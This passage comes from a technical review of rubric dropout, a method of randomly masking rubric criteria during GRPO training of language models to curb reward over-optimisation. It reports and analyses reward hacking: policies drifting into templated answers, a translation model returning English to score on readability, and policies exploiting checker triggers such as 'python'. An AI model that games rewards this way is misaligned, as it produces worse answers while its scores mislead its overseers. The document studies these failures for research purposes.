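| Medical: communication | 35.4 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 33.7 | 37.0 | 36.9 |
| Science: comparison | 41.9 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 | 34.5 |
| Science: limitation | 52.4 | 61.9 | 64.8 | 51.0 | 47.4 | 50.5 |
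| Science: impact | 48.9 | 58.3 | 58.0 | 41.2 | 47.9 | 43.7 |
| Science: example | 59.5 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 47.9 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

At 8B, the gains are largest for criteria that require some thought about the question. With 50% dropout, the pass rate rises by 14 points for comparisons and 12 for limitations, but only 4 for examples. Context-awareness, where the medical baseline was weakest, rises by nearly 13 points. Yang and colleagues think this suggests that dropout protects the criteria that are hardest for a policy to satisfy.

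The 4B results don't support that reading very well. Context-awareness barely changes at 50% and drops by 7 points at 30%. In science at 30%, examples improve about as much as comparisons do, and limitations get worse. At 50%, the overall science pass rate at step 600 is 38.2%, compared with 38.1% without dropout, so the 2-point gain in the late average had disappeared by the last checkpoint. Criteria that ask for citations almost always fail in every run, at both model sizes.

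The policies trained with dropout also wrote more varied text. In 8B science, the policy's entropy over steps 300 to 600 averaged 0.295 without dropout, 0.347 with independent dropout and 0.356 with Block Dropout. The order was the same in medicine, but the differences were smaller. Late in training, the policies without dropout mostly produced a template of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which is consistent with their low entropy.

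### Dropout rates and longer runs

Only the 8B medical model has results for a full range of rates:

| Dropout rate | 0 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late gold score | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Overclaim | 40.4 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 37.2 | 37.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that any rate from 30% to 50% gives most of the benefit, but the run at 40% gained only 0.4 points, a fifth of the gain at 50%. The dip at 40% has no obvious cause, so it probably reflects noise of a point or more between runs. Noise that large would also make the peak at 50% doubtful. The average for 60% covers only steps 400 to 540, because that run ended early. If its score was still falling, as in the other runs, the full average would be lower.

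Yang and colleagues tested whether dropout only delays the decline until after step 600, when the policy has seen the training data about 1.3 times. They continued the 8B runs with no dropout and with 50% dropout until each had made two full passes through the data. The dropout runs kept a higher gold score and lower overclaim throughout in both domains. Because these are continuations of the same runs, they extend the comparison to later steps but add no evidence about how much results vary by chance between runs.

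Yang and colleagues also compared gold scores at equal levels of overclaim. If dropout only slowed training, its run would pass through the same combinations of gold score and overclaim as the baseline, just later. After the first pass through the data, the dropout run's gold score was 0.2 to 2.5 points higher at every matched level in medicine and 1.6 points higher on average in science. This is mild evidence against a pure slowdown, and they treat it as only supporting evidence because they had one run per condition.

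### Would early stopping do as well?

Early stopping seems to give a final model at least as good as dropout does. Dropout hardly changed the peak gold score. Averaged over the six dropout runs in each domain, the peak was 0.2 points above the baseline's in medicine and 1.5 points above it in science. In every case, the baseline's peak was also higher than the late average of either dropout run. For 8B science, the baseline peaked at 67.5 and the dropout runs' late averages were at most 57.4, so keeping the baseline's checkpoint from around step 200 would give a much better model after a third of the training.

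A peak is the best of some 30 noisy scores, so it overstates how well that checkpoint would do on new prompts. This bias could explain the baseline peak's whole 1.1-point lead over the late dropout score for the 8B model in medicine, but it can't plausibly explain a 10-point difference in science. Choosing the checkpoint on separate prompts avoids the bias. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) does this with 500 HealthBench prompts and tests on 2,500 others.

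Early stopping needs a gold judge during training, but only occasionally. In science, training makes 1.3 passes through 29,418 prompts in 600 steps. That is about 64 prompts per step, and the training judge grades roughly 20,000 answers every 20 steps. Using a gold judge that costs 20 times as much to grade 368 test answers at the same interval would cost as much as having the training judge grade about 7,400 more. If the calls are of similar length, this would add a bit over a third to the judging bill, and checking every 40 steps would halve the added cost.

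A trainer may even manage without a gold judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that they call the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and sample ten answers to each test prompt.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token of those answers with the rubric in the prompt, $\ell^{\mathrm{cond}}$, and again without it, $\ell^{\mathrm{prompt}}$.
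3. Average the difference $\ell^{\mathrm{prompt}}-\ell^{\mathrm{cond}}$ over all answers.

The result is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric as it would with the rubric in view. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the score from a panel of three strong judges. The training judge's score peaked at or just before the final checkpoint, so it did not help detect over-optimisation.

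Stopping 100 steps late can lower the score substantially, though. The 8B science baseline lost about 5 points per 100 steps after its peak, which is most of what dropout gained. Dropout could be useful here, because a late stop loses fewer points when the decline is slower. Yang and colleagues didn't test dropout together with early stopping.

### Can a language model serve as the gold judge?

The gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also a language model that makes mistakes, so its errors could in principle explain the falling gold score. Yang and colleagues reply that a constant bias in the judge shifts every gold score by the same amount. Such a bias can't make the gold curve bend downwards while the proxy curve rises, and it cancels when the same judge compares two policies.

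The reply works if the judge's bias is constant, but its errors may vary with the answer. Suppose the gold judge undervalues long answers full of headings. As a policy drifts towards that style, its gold score would fall even if the content stayed the same, and a policy that drifted less would seem better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It is a particular concern in the science runs, where every late answer from the policies without dropout reached the length limit, so some of the lost points may be for material that the limit cut off. Answer lengths for the dropout runs would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

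The decline itself has decent support. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each of which agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. With this panel, they found growing exploitation of the same training judge, so the decline isn't specific to Sonnet. However, they didn't test dropout, so the evidence for its effect still comes from Sonnet alone.

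The apparent benefit of dropping criteria is largest in science, but strong judges can disagree badly there. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two strong judges compared answers from an untrained policy and a rubric-trained one without seeing a rubric. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in 1.2% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 90.3%. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighed these qualities differently.

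Judges agree more when they use a rubric. On medical criteria written by physicians, the same two judges ranked eleven models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Their absolute scores still differed widely, with one giving the untrained model 54.1 and the other 33.7. The order of the runs in the dropout experiments is therefore probably more reliable than the size of the gains. Yang and colleagues saved their policies' answers, so regrading them with a second strong judge would be an easy check.

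The other limitation is that the gold score only measures how well an answer meets a rubric, which a more accurate judge wouldn't fix. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria test whether the answer gets the key decision right for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave both sets of scores. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the fall came in the first 50 steps.

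If the policies in the dropout experiments behaved like this, their answers could have become less suitable long before the gold score peaked at step 240. Early stopping based on the gold score would also miss the problem. Yang and colleagues report no comparison that ignores the rubric, so it is unknown whether dropout helps or harms on this measure.

### Natural text and replication

These results don't show whether dropping criteria keeps a policy close to ordinary text, because Yang and colleagues don't report how likely the policy's answers are under the reference model. The entropy figures can't replace that measurement, because a policy can produce varied text that is very improbable under the reference model.

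A search up to early October 2026 found no independent replication. The original team published a post in September through Scale Labs, the research arm of the company where most of them work. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites Rubric Dropout without testing it. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes it as complementary to its own approach, which repairs faulty rubrics before training. *DRACO* (2026) trains agents with a similarly named "discriminative dropout", which removes criteria that almost every answer passes instead of masking criteria at random.

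## Why would masking help if the average reward stays the same?

If dropping rubric criteria does reduce over-optimisation, a likelier cause than randomness alone is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which makes heavily weighted criteria count for less in the average update. Randomness alone probably doesn't help, because when the trainer draws masks without regard to the answers, the policy still faces one fixed average reward, which it can learn to exploit like any other score. Flatter weights could have the same effect as GRPO's division without any randomness, but Yang and colleagues report no such comparison. The worked examples here are new calculations from the published formulas.

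### The fixed average

Let $R(y;m)$ be the reward for answer $y$ under mask $m$. If the mask doesn't depend on the answer, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,m}[R(y;m)]=\mathbb{E}_{y}[\bar R(y)],\qquad \bar R(y)=\mathbb{E}_m[R(y;m)].$$

The function $\bar R$ contains no randomness and is the same at every training step. Yang and colleagues also write their objective as an average over masks. They describe it as never optimising the same rubric twice, but the equation is equally consistent with the policy optimising one averaged rubric throughout training.

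*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* makes this objection to dropout inside a reward model. It first proves that a generator able to represent any distribution maximises expected reward by producing only the highest-scoring image. Dropout replaces the reward with its average over all dropout patterns, which is just another reward function, so the generator collapses onto the image that scores highest under that average. The paper supports this with an earlier experiment in which dropout rates above 0.95 failed to prevent the collapse.

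That experiment is in an appendix to *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), by Clark, Vicol and colleagues. They trained an image generator to score highly on a classifier that rates aesthetic quality, and added dropout to the classifier, hoping to make the images more varied. The images lost their variety even at a dropout rate of 0.95, the highest the appendix mentions. The published evidence is a set of sample images, with no measure of diversity and no comparison between rates, so it supports the objection only weakly.

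"Reward hacking" in the image papers mostly refers to this loss of variety, which the proof predicts even for a perfect reward. The proof doesn't show that the image that remains is bad. A neural network's average output over dropout patterns can differ from its ordinary output, so the averaged reward might be highest for a different, better image.

This is less likely with a rubric, because its score is a weighted sum. If each criterion is kept with probability $1-f$ and the trainer divides by the full rubric's weight, the average reward is $\bar R=(1-f)R$, so the same answer is best with or without masking. Dividing by the weight of the kept criteria instead changes this only slightly. In the earlier fever rubric, where each mask keeps three of six criteria, the average share of the criterion with weight 5 falls from 25% to 23%, and the share of each criterion with weight 2 rises from 10%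 to 11%. The objection is therefore stronger for rubrics than for the image rewards it was first raised against.

### Does the noise itself help?

Yang and colleagues suggest that masking works through the noise it adds. Write $\delta_{k,i}$ for answer $i$'s verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. Before division by the standard deviation, the answer's masked advantage is

$$u_i(m)=\sum_k m_k w_k\delta_{k,i},$$

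where $m_k$ is 1 if the mask keeps criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. If the trainer keeps each criterion independently with probability $1-f$, then $m_k$ has mean $1-f$ and variance $f(1-f)$. The terms are independent, so their means and variances add up:

$$\mathbb{E}_m[u_i]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_{k,i},\qquad \mathrm{Var}_m[u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_{k,i}^2.$$

The mean of the masked advantage is the full-rubric advantage times a constant. The variance depends on how the advantage is spread over the criteria, because each criterion's contribution is squared.

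Suppose one answer scores above the group mean because it meets one criterion of weight 5, and another because it meets five criteria of weight 1. Half the group meets each criterion, so each answer is 0.5 above the group mean on each criterion that it meets. Both answers have a full advantage of 2.5. At $f=0.5$, the means and variances are as follows.

| Source of the advantage | Mean | Variance |
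|---|---|---|
| One criterion of weight 5 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Five criteria of weight 1, masked independently | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Five criteria of weight 1, masked as one block | 1.25 | 1.56 |

The first answer gets either 2.5 or 0, while the second usually gets something in between. The actual algorithm drops a fixed number of criteria, which makes the second answer's advantage a little steadier still. When 15 of 30 criteria are kept, the variance of that advantage is 0.27.

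Under Block Dropout, the contributions add up within a block before squaring:

$$\mathrm{Var}_M[u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_b\Big(\sum_{k\in B_b}w_k\delta_{k,i}\Big)^2.$$

When five near-copies of one criterion are masked together as a block, a trick that satisfies all five produces as noisy an advantage as a trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion. But if two criteria in a block tend to get opposite verdicts, their contributions cancel, and masking them together adds less noise than masking them independently. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason to group criteria cautiously.

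From the variance formula, they argue that noisy gradients slow learning, so masking slows single-criterion exploits more than broad improvement. They are right to offer this only as intuition, because the analogy with ordinary dropout breaks down at an important step. Suppose a network adds up contributions $a_k$ to predict a target $t$, and training minimises the squared error. Under dropout, the average loss is

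$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\Big(t-\sum_k m_k a_k\Big)^2\Big]=\Big(t-(1-f)\sum_k a_k\Big)^2+f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2.$$

The last term is the same variance as before, and here it is part of what training minimises. This penalises the network for depending on a few large contributions. In a policy gradient, the advantage multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability, so the average update contains the mean of $u_i$ but not its variance, and there is no such penalty.

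Noise can still affect a finite run. For example, many trainers use Adam, an optimiser that takes shorter average steps for parameters with noisier gradients. But the mask's noise largely averages out for the tricks that worry Yang and colleagues most, such as a standard layout that satisfies "well-organized" wherever it appears. A training step in their science runs covers about 64 prompts, each with its own mask. If every rubric contained the generic criterion and $f$ were 0.5, a typical step would reward the template on 44% to 56% of prompts, which would reinforce it fairly reliably. Their claim that a template is never reliably reinforced, because the reward for it comes and goes, is true for one prompt but not for a whole step like this.

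The noise also affects answers that score well for good reasons, not only those that exploit the reward. For example, the heaviest criterion in a medical rubric may be the correct dose. An answer that stands out by getting the dose right would have a noisier advantage than one padded with material that satisfies many light criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric training already makes answers longer and less relevant, and favouring breadth could make this worse.

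Yang and colleagues observe that $f(1-f)$ is largest at $f=0.5$, which was also the best rate in their medical sweep, though they don't rely on the match. The match is weaker support than it seems, because halving every advantage makes no difference after GRPO's standardisation, so noise matters in proportion to the signal. The variance divided by the squared mean is proportional to $f/(1-f)$, which rises from 0.43 at a rate of 30% to 1 at 50% and 1.5 at 60%, with no peak at 50%.

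### What hidden incentives require

Economists have an older argument for unpredictable scoring. Students who don't know the exam questions have to study the whole syllabus. Similarly, a policy that can't predict which criteria will count might have to write a good answer. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when this reasoning holds for a paid worker.

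In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and knows which one is easier for him. The employer doesn't know this and wants effort on both. She can announce fixed pay rates, or she can commit to a coin toss that decides which task will earn the higher rate. The worker chooses his efforts before the toss. If they are unequal, his pay depends on the outcome, and he can reduce that risk by balancing them.

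The result depends on the worker's risk aversion, $r$. In the simplest case, he is paid only for the task picked by the toss, at a rate of 1. If effort on the harder task costs $c$ times as much, the gap between his efforts is $\ln(c)/r$ as long as he works on both tasks. With $c=1.2$ and $r=2$, he puts 0.26 units into the easy task and 0.17 into the hard one. With $r=1$, he puts in 0.31 and 0.12. Below about $r=0.4$, he puts nothing into the hard task.

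A risk-neutral worker cares only about average pay, so he treats the coin toss as equivalent to fixed, equal rates and works only on the easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove that whenever the worker is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, the employer does better with a fixed scheme.

A policy trained on expected reward is risk-neutral in this sense, because a reward that is 5 half the time counts the same, on average, as a certain 2.5. The economic result therefore gives no reason to expect masking to help such a policy. Even risk aversion may not be enough, since Ederer and colleagues point out that in a related model, where effort changes only the probability of success, the coin toss gives the worker no reason to balance his efforts.

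A trainer who wants risk aversion can build it into the reward. The judge has already graded every criterion, so the trainer could average the square root of an answer's points over all masks. At $f=0.5$, an answer that meets one criterion of weight 5 would earn 1.12, and an answer that meets five criteria of weight 1 would earn 1.52, although both average 2.5 points. This reward favours breadth at every step without any random masking during training, but that means it would also favour padding.

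### Dividing by the standard deviation

The variance formula describes the advantage before GRPO divides it by the group's standard deviation. Yang and colleagues note that this standard deviation also depends on the mask, but they don't work out the consequence. The average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, so masking can change the average update even when the average reward stays the same.

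Suppose a rubric has two criteria with weights 9 and 1, whose verdicts are independent and vary equally within the group. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be an answer's deviations from the group mean and $\sigma$ their common standard deviation. With the full rubric, the advantage is

$$A=\frac{9z_1+z_2}{\sigma\sqrt{9^2+1^2}},$$

so the first criterion has nine times the pull of the second. Now let the mask keep one criterion at random. When only the first remains, the advantage is $9z_1/(9\sigma)=z_1/\sigma$. When only the second remains, it is $z_2/\sigma$. The average is

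$$\mathbb{E}_m[A(m)]=\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{z_1}{\sigma}+\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{z_2}{\sigma},$$

and the pull is now 1:1. Masking followed by standardisation has cancelled the weights.

This example is extreme, because Yang and colleagues always keep at least three criteria. In the fever rubric, if all six verdicts vary equally and independently, the heaviest criterion has 2.5 times the pull of the lightest. Keeping three at random lowers this ratio to about 2.1. In a rubric of 30 criteria made from five such sets, keeping 15 lowers it to about 2.4. The effect in real rubrics may be closer to that in the six-criterion rubric, since most criteria in Yazdani and colleagues' data got the same verdict for every answer in a group and so had no pull.

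Other research confirms that the division changes what training optimises. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, Bay and Yearick show that GRPO optimises $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the success rate, while the same method without the division optimises $p$. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a bonus for diverse answers and calculates how training splits probability between two answers. Standardisation shifted the split by up to 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the prediction. The reward there depends on the other answers in the group, so the size of the shift doesn't apply to rubrics.

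#### Flatter weights without randomness

Two existing methods apply the same equalisation at every step without a mask. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, standardise each reward separately within the group and then add up the results:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{MO}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{R_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(R_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_k)}.$$

If a mask keeps one of $K$ criteria at random, the average advantage is this sum divided by $K$, provided the answers differ on every criterion. *GDPO* (2026) also standardises each reward separately, then standardises the total over the whole batch. It does this to preserve distinctions between combinations of rewards that ordinary GRPO would treat alike.

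Ichihara and colleagues prove that under ordinary GRPO, rewards with a larger spread dominate the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two rewards weighted 9 and 1, the correlations are 0.99 and 0.11. If each reward is standardised separately, both correlations are 0.71.

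They tested the method on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In English-to-Japanese translation, the readability score varied more than the accuracy score. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and in one published example it returned an English sentence instead of a Japanese one and scored 0.99 for readability.

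GPT-4o-mini, which supplied none of the training reward, then compared the trained models' translations with those of the untrained models. The model that had stopped writing Japanese won 35.6% of these comparisons after ordinary GRPO and 68.8% after separate standardisation. Separate standardisation also had the highest win rate in the other four combinations of model and language pair. Flattening the rewards can therefore reduce reward hacking without any randomness, at least when the policy neglects one of two objectives. This may not hold for a rubric with 30 criteria and an unreliable judge.

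Flattening could also do harm. In the fever rubric, it shifts some of the training signal from the right dose to headings and plain language. This helps only if the judge grades the low-weight criteria more accurately, or if the policy was neglecting something useful among them. A mask that leaves few criteria on which the answers differ can also amplify a new trick. If only one answer in 16 satisfies the last such criterion, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 1 when half the answers satisfy it.

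The missing experiment would keep the average update but remove the randomness. The trainer could compute the standardised advantages under a few hundred masks and use their average, with no extra judge calls. If this run limited over-optimisation as much as dropout does, the cause would be the change in weighting. If it did no better than the full rubric, the randomness would matter. The average update would still differ slightly from dropout's because GRPO's clipping limits how far an update can change an answer's probability.

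Yang and colleagues tested one deterministic reweighting method, POW3R, and it did worse than no dropout. But POW3R gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ most, so it concentrates influence on those criteria, whereas dropout tends to spread it. POW3R's poor result is therefore little evidence about how flatter weights would perform.

A second useful test would combine masking with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. If the trainer also divided the points by the full weight, the average update would be exactly $1-f$ times the full-rubric update, so any remaining benefit couldn't come from flattening.

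### A smaller reward against the same penalty

Without standardisation, masking can also act through the size of the reward. If the trainer doesn't scale the masked reward back up, the objective with a KL penalty becomes

$$(1-f)\,\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=(1-f)\left(\mathbb{E}[R]-\frac{\lambda}{1-f}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right).$$

The policy behaves as if the penalty coefficient were $\lambda/(1-f)$. At $f=0.5$ the penalty doubles, and at $f=0.95$ it is 20 times as strong.

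In the earlier example, two texts have reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1. With $\lambda=1$, the best policy writes the second text with probability 0.405. If masking halves the average reward, that probability falls to 0.292, and the KL divergence from the reference model falls from 0.109 to 0.024. The policy stays closer to ordinary text, but setting $\lambda=2$ without masking gives exactly the same optimum. Any experiment that masks rewards under a KL penalty therefore needs a comparison run with a stronger penalty.

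This can't explain much of the rubric results, because Yang and colleagues mention no KL penalty and standardisation removes the factor of $1-f$ anyway. If they did use one, a weaker form of the effect would remain. Their measurements imply that at a 50% dropout rate, an answer's masked reward correlates at about 0.89 with its full-rubric reward. The average masked advantage is then about 0.89 times as large in the direction of the full-rubric advantage, so a fixed penalty would be about 12% stronger relative to it.

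Reward scale also doesn't explain the null result for zeroing whole rewards, because the update printed in Lee and Lim's paper has no separate penalty that a smaller reward would be weighed against.

### Training stops before the optimum

The objection that masking leaves the average reward unchanged applies to where training would end if it continued indefinitely. Real runs stop much earlier, and the policy may learn useful behaviour first and shortcuts later. A mask that slows all learning would then leave the policy at an earlier, better stage when the run ends.

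Standardised masking slows learning by different amounts for different criteria. In the fever rubric with three of six criteria kept, the average pull of the heaviest criterion falls to 65% of its full-rubric value, and that of the lightest to 78%. In a simple model, the time a rare behaviour takes to become common is inversely proportional to its pull, so a shortcut that depends on the heaviest criterion would take about 1.5 times as long to spread, and one that depends on the lightest about 1.3 times. A shortcut that would normally take over at step 450 might not do so before a 600-step run ends, but one that normally takes over at step 70 would still have plenty of time. Useful behaviour that the same criteria reward would be delayed by the same factor.

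The two-epoch runs are mild evidence that dropout does more than cause a delay, because the dropout policies had higher gold scores at equal overclaim. The same gap appears in the 600-step runs of the 8-billion-parameter model. In medicine at 40% overclaim, the gold score was 31.3% with a dropout rate of 50% and 28.5% without dropout. In science at 35% overclaim, it was 52.5% with dropout and 50.8% without.

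The timing also casts doubt on whether redrawing the masks matters. In science, the runs begin to separate after their peaks near step 200, but no prompt gets a second mask until about step 460. Up to that point, permanently deleting a random half of every rubric before training would give the policy the same kind of signal. Redrawing can therefore explain only differences that arise during later passes, and a run with permanently shortened rubrics would show how large those are.

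## What have random, noisy and alternating rewards done in other experiments?

In most other experiments, moderate randomness in the reward slowed learning a little or changed nothing. The famous exception is a model that improved at mathematics when a coin toss decided its rewards, probably because the training brought out abilities it already had. Few of these experiments could detect over-optimisation. The most relevant experiment suggests that an unreliable reward protects against tricks for earning reward only if good answers keep earning their full reward, which a random mask doesn't ensure.

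### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Each answer earned 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. Within 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. The gain was similar when the probability of earning 1 was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points.

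The average advantage under a random reward is zero, so an ordinary policy gradient would not push the model in any consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to GRPO's clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability up or down once it has moved too far in that direction since the answer was generated. Suppose the limits are 20% up and 20% down. A token with a probability of 0.05 gets no upward push above 0.06 and no downward push below 0.04. A token at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping only limits how far it can fall. Random pushes therefore tend to make tokens that are already likely even more likely.

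This model often reasons in Python code, though it can't run it. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code, and it got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to 95.6%. With clipping disabled, random rewards produced no robust improvement in about 650 steps, and the outcome depended heavily on the random seed.

The gain may also reflect a starting score that was too low. Starting the untrained model's answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a gain of 19.4 points from a prompt unrelated to the problem, almost as much as from coin-toss rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, it should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which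 needs no training.

Another possible explanation is that the model had memorised the test. According to *Checking the Checkers*, when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. On AIME 2025, a competition newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, which also fits this explanation.

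The explanation is still in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* summarises that paper's case as two claims, that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal and that models outside the Qwen family also improve. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, however, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

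The effect of random rewards may depend as much on the prompt as on the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a maths problem before the tokens greatly changed the outcome after 500 steps, although the reward was equally uninformative with or without it. The proposed explanation is that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

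A coin toss has no flaw to exploit, so none of this work measures over-optimisation. The same effect seems unlikely to be the main cause of dropout's gains, though it could contribute, since Yang and colleagues trained only Qwen policies. Their runs with and without dropout started from the same models, and dropout left the policies with higher entropy, whereas the coin toss concentrated the policy on one habit. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* warns against testing methods on a single model family, and a dropout run on Llama or OLMo would address that.

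### Flipped rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped a correct checker's rewards on a random share of questions, so that every right answer to those questions earned 0 and every wrong one 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started near 5% and peaked at 75.85% with no rewards flipped and at 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. At 50%, where the reward carries no information, training failed, so even within the Qwen family random rewards don't always help.

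A simple model explains why so much noise does so little damage. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share $\rho_+$ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho_-$ of good ones, with no other pattern to its errors. If the correct reward $r$ is 0 or 1, the average observed reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r]=\rho_+ + J\,r,\qquad J=1-\rho_+-\rho_-.$$

Subtracting the group's mean removes $\rho_+$ and leaves a signal scaled by $J$. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues find that such noise merely slows learning if $J$ is positive but reverses it if $J$ is negative. Flipping 40% of rewards gives $J=0.2$, a weak signal in the right direction, and flipping 50% gives $J=0$. A random mask instead multiplies the signal by $1-f$, which is never negative, so on average it can't teach the policy the opposite of what the scorer rewards.

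A trainer who knows the error rates can undo the distortion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two corrections, one of which makes the reward unbiased. For this noise model, that means replacing the reward with $(\tilde r-\rho_+)/J$. The equivalent for a mask would be dividing the reward by $1-f$, but GRPO's standardisation would cancel that factor.

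#### Which results flip together

The closest parallel to a rubric mask comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. Each test is like a rubric criterion that is judged without error. They flipped 10% of the test results during training, in four patterns, and scored the trained models on 90 other problems with no results flipped. The table gives the score at the last checkpoint.

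| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests, for all answers to a prompt | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for all answers to a prompt | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for one answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

On Qwen3 8B, flipping a test for all answers, which resembles a shared mask, lowered the score by 0.3 points. Flipping it for one answer, which resembles separate masks, lowered it by 3.2 points. This supports Yang and colleagues' choice of one mask per prompt, but only modestly, because each pattern had only two runs on Qwen3 8B and one on GLM4 9B, where the final scores are only half a point apart.

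Lv and colleagues had expected the reverse. They flipped the rewards for whole questions because they thought that flipping individual answers would slow convergence but have little effect on final performance. The algebra supports Plesner and colleagues, at least for GRPO. Flipping the whole group turns every advantage $A_i$ into $-A_i$, so at a flip rate of $p$ the average advantage is $(1-2p)A_i$, which preserves the comparison between answers. Flipping one answer changes its rank within the group and the standard deviation that divides every answer's reward.

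Flips are harsher than omissions, so the rates need converting. A shared flip multiplies a test's contribution to the advantage by −1 with probability $p$. Before standardisation, this multiplier has mean $1-2p$ and variance $4p(1-p)$, compared with $1-f$ and $f(1-f)$ for a mask. The ratio of variance to squared mean is the same for both when

$$f=4p(1-p).$$

By this measure, flipping 10% of tests is as noisy as dropping 36% of them, and dropping half is as noisy as flipping about 15%. Plesner and colleagues tested higher rates only for flips of the whole group. With three to six runs per rate, Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of the clean baseline up to 20% flips, though the 95% interval at that rate runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. It lost about 2 points at 30% and much more at 40% and above. Dropping half of a rubric should therefore reduce performance only slightly, which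 is consistent with the nearly unchanged training rewards in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

Some models and setups tolerate random flips less well. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips in Lv and colleagues' experiments, even though $J$ is still 0.4 at that rate. It also describes El Mansouri and colleagues' work, where random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Their setup had a KL penalty, a fixed number of epochs and no clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. The penalty probably matters too, because at $J=0.4$ it is 2.5 times as strong relative to the reward as it is without flips.

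Plesner and colleagues also say that nobody has tested whether this noise improves generalisation. Their results show that a policy can learn despite noise, but the case for masking depends on the stronger claim that noise helps.

### Errors that a policy can exploit

A policy can't learn to cause random flips because it can't predict them, but many of a judge's errors depend on what the answer contains. *Checking the Checkers* summarises experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in the checker for arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

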